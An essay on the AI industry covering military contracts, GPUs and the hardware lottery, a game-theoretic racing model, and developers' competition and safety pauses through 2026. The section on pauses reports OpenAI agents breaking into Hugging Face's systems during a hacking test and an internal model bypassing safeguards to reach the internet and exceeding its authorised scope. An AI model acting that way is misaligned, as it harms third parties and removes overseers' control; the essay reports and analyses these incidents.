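In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video with machine learning under Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. Google said in June that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards published principles that ruled out work on AI weapons. Anduril, a young defence company, took on work for the project.

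Leung expected the industry to split. A few visible companies would refuse military work on ethical grounds, and less visible ones, such as Anduril and the traditional defence contractors, would accept it.

Instead, well-known companies loosened their limits on military work. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons in February 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government obtained the technology, as Leung expected, but public criticism held back well-known companies much less than she thought it would.

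The main dispute was about the terms of use. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

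Leung's point about the state as a customer helps explain this. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract because it earned billions from businesses, whereas an aerospace company in the same position might have had to give in. The supply-chain label was a more serious threat, because it could also stop defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their military work.

Her prediction of a split was therefore half right. Some companies accept terms that others reject, but few leading developers refuse military work altogether. The prediction would have been wrong if the main developers had jointly refused and the Pentagon had found no adequate substitute.

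### The influence of researchers

Leung predicted that AI researchers would lose political influence and that Google's retreat from Project Maven would prove unusual. In 2018, Amazon and Microsoft had already kept government contracts that their employees opposed. She also notes that in the 1980s computer scientists campaigned against a military AI programme.

Leung's prediction is hard to grade because she uses "researchers" in two ways. Her model defines them as people at universities and non-profit institutions, but most of her AI examples are employees of companies. Academics have clearly lost ground to industry, which now produces most of the leading models. Leung also expected limits on researchers' movement, and in 2020 Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. She thought the state might also review papers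 before publication, but companies have done more to reduce openness by keeping their methods secret.

Employee pressure has had mixed results. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They used their strength to support their boss, however, and many had shares whose value was at risk. Google dismissed about 50 people after protests in April 2024 over a contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees publicly backed Anthropic's limits on military use, but the Pentagon did not accept those limits.

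In July 2026 employees tried again with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Leung allowed that AI researchers might be unusually international and committed to a common cause. The letter suggests that many of them still want a say, though it is weaker evidence that they have one. Developers paused some of their work later that summer, but after security incidents involving their own models, which would have put pressure on them anyway.

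Leung was right about academics and is probably right so far about employees. Stronger evidence against her would be a company giving up a profitable contract or delaying a model because its staff insisted, without an accident or new law forcing the decision. Google met that standard in 2018 when it withdrew from Project Maven, although the contract was small.

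## Deep learning and the graphics processor

Academic researchers have lost ground to AI companies largely because modern AI needs more computing power than most universities can afford. Most of that power comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its competitors first sold for video games. These chips made one approach to AI, deep learning, much cheaper to try, although the games industry had no plans for AI.

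Deep learning uses neural networks, which are connected layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value to the next layer. To train a network, a computer compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

### Why games chips suit neural networks

A layer of 1,000 units, each with 1,000 inputs, needs a million multiplications per example. *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019) estimates that *d* examples, *L* layers and *n* inputs require roughly *d* × *L* × *n*² operations, so 1,000 examples and ten such layers require about 10 billion. Within a layer, no multiplication depends on the result of another, so a chip can do thousands at once.

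A computer's central processing unit (CPU) has a few powerful cores, and much of the chip's area goes to storing data and working out which instruction comes next. Drawing a video game's images means repeating the same short calculation for millions of pixels, so designers of graphics processing units (GPUs) used most of their transistors for arithmetic.

Engineers had built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but the chips never found a large market. GPUs already had one among gamers. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that competition for gamers' business had driven GPU prices down, and that GPUs could speed up training by a factor of 50 or more. Researchers could also no longer just wait for faster CPUs, because CPUs were improving more slowly. Jeff Dean of Google wrote in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*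 (2019) that CPU performance doubled every 18 months from 1985 to 2003, but that by the late 2010s engineers expected a doubling to take 20 years.

### From CUDA to the transformer

Early scientific users of GPUs had to write their calculations as if they were drawing pictures. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers write general calculations for its GPUs in a version of the C language. CUDA worked on gaming cards as well as expensive professional ones, so a student could learn it on a home computer, but Nvidia made it only for its own chips.

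In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. The network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming GPUs. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years, nearly all the leading entrants were using deep networks and GPUs.

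Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly processed a text one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before, which left much of a GPU idle. A transformer compares every word with every other in a step called attention. A text of *n* words produces an *n*-by-*n* table of scores, which set how much each word affects the others. A text of 1,000 words has a million scores, which a GPU can calculate together as one large multiplication. The Google team gave faster parallel training as a main reason for the design. The design's weakness is that doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores.

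### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that first lost and then won. Researchers had most of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time were too slow to show what those methods could do, and most of the field worked on other approaches.

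Hooker compares a Google system of 2012, which used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats, with one from the following year that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The Google system suggests that deep learning would probably still have succeeded without video games, but first at companies that could afford thousands of processors rather than in a university laboratory with two gaming cards.

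Hooker thinks the next good idea could lose in the same way. In 2017 Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsule networks, which group units together to keep track of the position and angle of an object's parts. Two Google researchers reported in 2019 that these networks ran poorly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. By Hooker's figures, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so nobody builds one to test a speculative idea. This is good evidence that unusual ideas are expensive to test, but it does not show that capsule networks would have beaten other methods on hardware that suited them.

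*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to transformers, and warns that hardware designed for them could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. A text-diffusion model starts with a scrambled or blank passage and improves many words at once over several rounds. Text diffusion is a poor example of the problem, because the best-known text-diffusion models use transformers internally, and working on many words at once suits a GPU. In 2025 the company Inception reported that its diffusion model for writing code produced more than 1,000 word fragments a second on an ordinary Nvidia data-centre chip. Ideas that need a different kind of arithmetic are at a greater disadvantage, and an article from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, calls such an idea "at best a high-risk long shot".

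Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for chips still in development, which gives manufacturers a reason to finish the chips. But manufacturers usually give more weight to their existing customers.

### How the lead grew

After AlexNet, Nvidia redesigned its chips for AI customers. Its Volta design of 2017 was the first with tensor cores, circuits dedicated to neural-network arithmetic, and AMD later added similar "matrix cores", as *Neural Rendering and Its Hardware Acceleration* (2024) describes. Volta's tensor cores could perform about 125 trillion operations a second, compared with about 16 trillion for the chip's general-purpose circuits. This improvement mainly benefited methods built on large matrix multiplications.

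Better chips made larger models affordable, and larger models brought in customers and investors, whose money bought more chips. Nvidia's revenue from data centres rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. Over the same period its annual research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion.

Several kinds of increasing returns reinforce this loop. A chip costs the same to design whether Nvidia sells a thousand or a million, so the design cost per chip falls as sales rise. Sales also pay for the next design, and engineers learn from customers' problems. CUDA adds a network effect, because programmers who know it write tools that make Nvidia's chips more useful to the next buyer, much as QWERTY typists made QWERTY typewriters more useful to offices. By early 2025 Nvidia counted nearly 6 million developers using its software. Vannuccini and Prytkova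 point out that companies which control hardware and programming tools can also affect how algorithms develop.

The step from computing power to better models, by contrast, has diminishing but predictable returns. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a tenfold increase in computing power lowered a language model's prediction error by only about 11 per cent. But a small reduction in error could make a model useful for new tasks. The loop depends on customers continuing to value such improvements at more than their cost.

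### A narrower field, run by companies

Two groups of researchers measured how AI research changed as deep learning spread. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined whether it was concentrating on fewer subjects. They collected 1.84 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, and picked out those on AI. An algorithm then grouped words that often appear together into topics. After dropping the vaguest, they had 557 topics and measured their diversity in three ways:

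- **Balance** is how evenly the research is spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the shares. Four topics with a quarter of the papers each score 0.25, while one with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each score 0.52, so a higher score means less diversity.
- **Weitzman diversity** is how different the topics are from one another, whatever their size.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** combines the two by multiplying the topics' shares by the distances between them.

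The number of AI papers grew so fast that 60 per cent of those in the collection appeared after 2018, but diversity had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods, ethics and uses such as health care. Their work was also more influential. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites Klinger and his co-authors' finding that papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as others.

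Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of research topics stagnated, which is a weaker result than the narrowing in their title. Their data end in August 2020 and leave out work that companies kept secret. Counting topics can also miss a change of method, because papers on medicine, translation and robotics count as different topics even if they all use neural networks. Still, Klinger and colleagues give a good reason to expect too little variety. If deep learning disappoints, everyone will benefit from having an alternative ready, but only the researchers who keep working on one make the sacrifices.

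Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson studied the move of AI research to companies in a 2023 *Science* article. They combined data on jobs, conference papers, model sizes and results on 20 standard tests.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs who joined industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Leading conference papers with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
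| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time industry, alone or with universities, led the tests | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones, measured by number of weights, an imperfect proxy for computing power. In Canada, academic demand for GPUs on the national research network had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the network could meet only a fifth of that demand. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being "priced out". Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* adds that companies also have better access to data and skilled staff.

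The cost of competing has continued to rise. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or roughly eightyfold every five years. According to the United Nations University's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset sizes for several of their largest models. Outsiders can therefore learn less from the leading models, and fewer can afford to build their own.

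### Did deep learning win because it works better?

One objection to Hooker's argument is that neural networks beat their rivals on merit, since GPUs were available to everyone. In 2008 a team at Berkeley used a GPU to train support vector machines, then a popular alternative, 9 to 35 times faster than on a CPU. The extra speed did not lead to a breakthrough like AlexNet's, whereas neural networks kept improving with more data and larger models. They now translate, write software and predict the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier method.

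This makes it unlikely that deep learning was a poor choice in 2012. But its performance today also reflects more than a decade of heavy investment that no rival method received, so it is weak evidence of how well the rivals might have performed with similar investment. The comparison between light-water reactors and their competitors has the same problem. The weak claim of path dependence is convincing here, since chips made for video games affected when deep learning succeeded and who developed it first, but there is little evidence so far for the strong claim that a better method lost.

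People who say AI is locked in may mean the supplier, the type of chip or the method. These can change separately.

| Change | New supplier | New type of chip | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer moves from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's | Yes | No | No |
| Transformer moves from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's AI chips | Yes | Partly | No |
| Another neural network replaces the transformer on Nvidia's GPUs | No | No | Partly |
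| Hand-written rules on CPUs replace deep learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Leaving Nvidia

In 2016 Google announced its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that could run trained neural networks but not train them. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), by Google's own engineers, says the chip did 30 times as much of this work per watt as contemporary GPUs. In the 18 months after the announcement, investors put $1.5 billion into 45 companies designing similar chips. Alibaba and Amazon began designing their own.

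By 2025 these chips could support leading models. Google said it had trained Gemini 3, released that November, on TPUs. In October Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Anthropic also continued to use Nvidia's GPUs.

Companies of this size can afford to rewrite their software for a new chip. Smaller ones rely on programming frameworks such as PyTorch, which let a developer describe a network without writing separate instructions for each kind of chip. A framework is a gateway technology, like the rotary converter in electricity supply, although most have worked best on Nvidia's hardware. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta, which created PyTorch, to make PyTorch run better on TPUs. If that succeeds, CUDA will matter less to developers who use it only through a framework.

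American export controls gave Chinese developers another reason to leave Nvidia. Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained a language model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. In January 2026 the developer Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. But in August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that another developer, DeepSeek, had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Developers can switch chips more easily for running a finished model than for training one, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without serious faults.

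Nvidia is still the largest supplier of AI chips, but the biggest developers can now choose another. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's providing much of the rest.

### Leaving the GPU and the transformer

Most of Nvidia's rivals also design their chips around matrix multiplication. TPUs, Trainium and Ascend are even more specialised for it than GPUs are, so a developer who switches to them gains a new supplier but may find unusual methods harder to run. Cerebras, an American company, makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that keeps much more memory next to its processors, which speeds up answers. OpenAI began using it for a fast coding model in February 2026. A new type of chip can also strengthen the existing supplier. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed designs from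 Groq, another maker of fast chips for running models.

Some newer designs avoid the transformer's full table of scores. Mamba, which two American researchers introduced in December 2023, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length of a text only doubles the work. In 2024 they released a second version that relied more on matrix multiplication, and its central step ran two to eight times faster on Nvidia's chips. They made their design more competitive with the transformer by adapting it to the hardware, as one would expect from Hooker's argument.

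Several companies now combine the two approaches. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi Linear, in which only one layer in four uses full attention. Moonshot reported that the model generated output up to six times faster on very long texts. Nvidia released its own mixture of Mamba and transformer layers that December.

By contrast, MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a form of attention that needs less computation for most layers of a model in January 2025, then returned to full attention in October. The company said the alternative had done worse on multi-step reasoning and had less mature software. The first reason suggests that full attention was chosen on merit, and the second is a disadvantage of the kind Hooker describes. All these models are still neural networks that run on chips built for matrix multiplication, so they offer little evidence about how a method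 outside deep learning would do with similar investment.

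## The race between AI developers since 2022

An AI developer can get ahead of its rivals by buying more chips, finding a better method, or spending less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. It appeared nine years before ChatGPT, when such a race was still hypothetical.

### Lead divided by enmity

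In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

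Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can finish first only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore has no reason to cut its precautions as long as

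s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which rearranges to

s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, that level is 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth nearly 0.5 to the runner-up, compared with 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32 for staying behind. The runner-up would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to do the same. If enmity were only 0.3, the same lead would let the leader be completely safe.

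What the teams know has a surprising effect on the chance of disaster. The table shows this chance for two sets of invented inputs. It applies the paper's formulas to two teams whose capabilities are random, with every value in the range equally likely.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
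| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so it has less reason to make one. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. Public information is less dangerous when enmity between the teams is low, because a modest lead is then enough for complete safety.

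More competitors usually increase the chance of disaster. In a model with public information, enmity set to 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1, that chance is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. These percentages follow from the model's inputs and are not estimates of the real danger.

### What the model leaves out

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI, describes several pressures that are missing from the model. A company that sells an unsafe product can lose customers, damage its reputation, face lawsuits and provoke new regulation. It also deals with the same customers and regulators repeatedly, so taking a shortcut today can hurt it later. The race may have no finish line, and being first may not be worth much if latecomers can copy the leader cheaply.

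Askell and colleagues expected the pressures to make products safe to be weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers find it hard to judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, just as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians. Askell and colleagues think competitors are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, if all of them gain a lot from cooperating, and if all of them lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little when others break their word and gains little by breaking its own.

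The teams in the model cannot make agreements. Real companies could, and they could let outsiders inspect them so that each could check whether the others were keeping their promises. The information in the table is about a rival's capability, which shows a company how far it would have to cut safety to win. Inspections could also show that the rival is taking proper precautions, which would give the company a reason not to cut safety at all.

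### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free preview on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within about two months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now calls that version a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

Google already had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, called LaMDA, but had not released it widely. In December 2022 its executives told staff that Google had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did, because people relied on its search engine for correct answers. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's management declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company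 lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some users, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations, but it began relaxing the limit within days.

Competition appears to have overridden Google's caution about releasing a chatbot, though that caution was itself largely commercial. Before ChatGPT, Google's managers thought a faulty chatbot would hurt the company more than a late one. Afterwards they thought the opposite, although LaMDA was no safer in February 2023 than it had been in November 2022.

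Anthropic is a better example of a company that held back for another reason. It had a working version of its Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but kept it private. Amodei later said this was partly because the company feared setting off a race. One company's restraint could delay a race only until another company started one, as OpenAI did a few months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

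In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI.

Competition also affected testing. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some people testing OpenAI's newer models had only days. That month OpenAI also revised its safety rules to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Shorter testing was not necessarily worse, since automated tests may have replaced some of the slower ones. The rule change is stronger evidence of competitive pressure, because it explicitly made OpenAI's precautions depend on those of its least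 careful competitor.

### Money that makes waiting expensive

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022. They spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Data centres account for most of the growth, though not all of the spending is for AI.

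Developers' revenue grew quickly too. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

This spending helps keep the race going. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre, or signed a long contract to rent one, has to pay whether or not it trains a new model. Chips also lose value as better ones arrive. A pause that would have been cheap for a small laboratory in 2022 was therefore very expensive by 2026. But a company with large sales from existing models can postpone the next one without running out of money.

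### A promise withdrawn, and pauses after accidents

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the rule in the racing model, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

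Anthropic's original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what anyone else did. Pausing alone might have left less careful companies in front, but Anthropic weakened the promise before an emergency had tested it, so this is a fairly clear case of competition overriding caution.

OpenAI's pauses that summer had a different cause. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake.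 He added that AI developers, unlike racing drivers, had made no formal agreement to do so.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

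NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". That is probably true, but continuing would also have been risky for the business. A developer whose agents attack other companies can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, and few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decisions. The pauses still count against the simplest version of the racing model, since concerns about liability and reputation evidently slowed a leading developer.

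### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet.

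Amodei thought the proposed pause of 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With the models of 2026, he thought, even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer would give outside experts access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
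- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify them.

The first step addresses the problem of trust that Askell and her co-authors identified, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can check that the others are slowing down too. The second may break antitrust law, since it requires competitors to agree to hold back their products. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The railways of the American South changed their gauge together more easily because they already had a cartel, which AI companies are not allowed to form.

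Altman agreed with Amodei almost at once, and Musk also supported Amodei. President Trump was sceptical, as was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells fewer chips if developers train fewer models. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges worried some start-ups that depend on the two companies' models.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's limits

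Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. By then, Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei insisted no security incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic was also moving staff from making models more capable to making them safer. Dozens had already moved and more than 100 were to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After training any model that advanced the state of the art, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, which would give researchers time to study it. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait about 60 to 90 days, which regulators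 could extend. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he proposes.

If Amodei's account is right, this is the best example so far of a developer acting cautiously despite competition, because Anthropic slowed down without being forced to by an accident. It may have given up little, however. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei described the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

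Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to look careful. Its initial public offering on 19 November had raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Democrats, some of whom wanted new restrictions on AI, were due to take control of Congress in January. Part of the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, and those weights are Anthropic's most valuable property. The company's shares rose on the day of the essay, by 5 per cent in one report and 16 per cent in another. A six-week delay evidently did not alarm investors, though a six-month delay would test them more.

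Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold. OpenAI says it wants common standards to avoid putting more careful developers "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*.

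OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders cannot easily compare their results.

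OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. Perplexity measures capability, so publishing it would not solve this problem. In the racing model, information about capability can make a race more dangerous, especially between hostile teams that are close together. Publishing perplexity would help only if the figures triggered safeguards that every developer had to adopt and inspectors could check.

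The two companies differ most on enforcement. Amodei asked Congress to require tests and audits and to give regulators the power to block a model's training or release. OpenAI's essay did not say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. UA.News draws this contrast in a longer Chinese version of its article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

### Is there also a race to the top?

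Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, precautions can give a company a competitive advantage, whereas in the racing model they only slow it down.

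He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

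Still, OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's commitment to admit the evaluators, which is some evidence for Amodei's argument. Companies seem able to push one another into measures that are visible and fairly cheap, but it is less clear that they can do the same for expensive ones. When OpenAI published its own proposals on 30 November, it did not announce a matching delay to its next model.

### Talks between the United States and China

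American developers say they cannot slow down much if Chinese ones do not. Anthropic has argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead, and that their large lead in computing power will let them if they do not help China catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants to combine safety talks with continued limits on chip sales to China.

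When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

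On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue between the two countries. He expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that neither side should have illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safety rules because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

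The agreement does not limit training or releases in either country, so it does not constrain the race itself. A channel for communicating about incidents could still prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Sharing test methods could also make a later agreement easier to verify, because each side would understand what the other was measuring.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China. If Amodei would not, competition with China cannot be his main reason for continuing.

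### Who gains from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues in reports such as *Artificial Power* (2025) that the largest American developers use the idea of a race with China to obtain public support and resist regulation.

There is good evidence that companies cite competition with China to argue for policies that favor them. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured notes advising him to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. It argued that America would effectively lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use such material freely and American ones could not.

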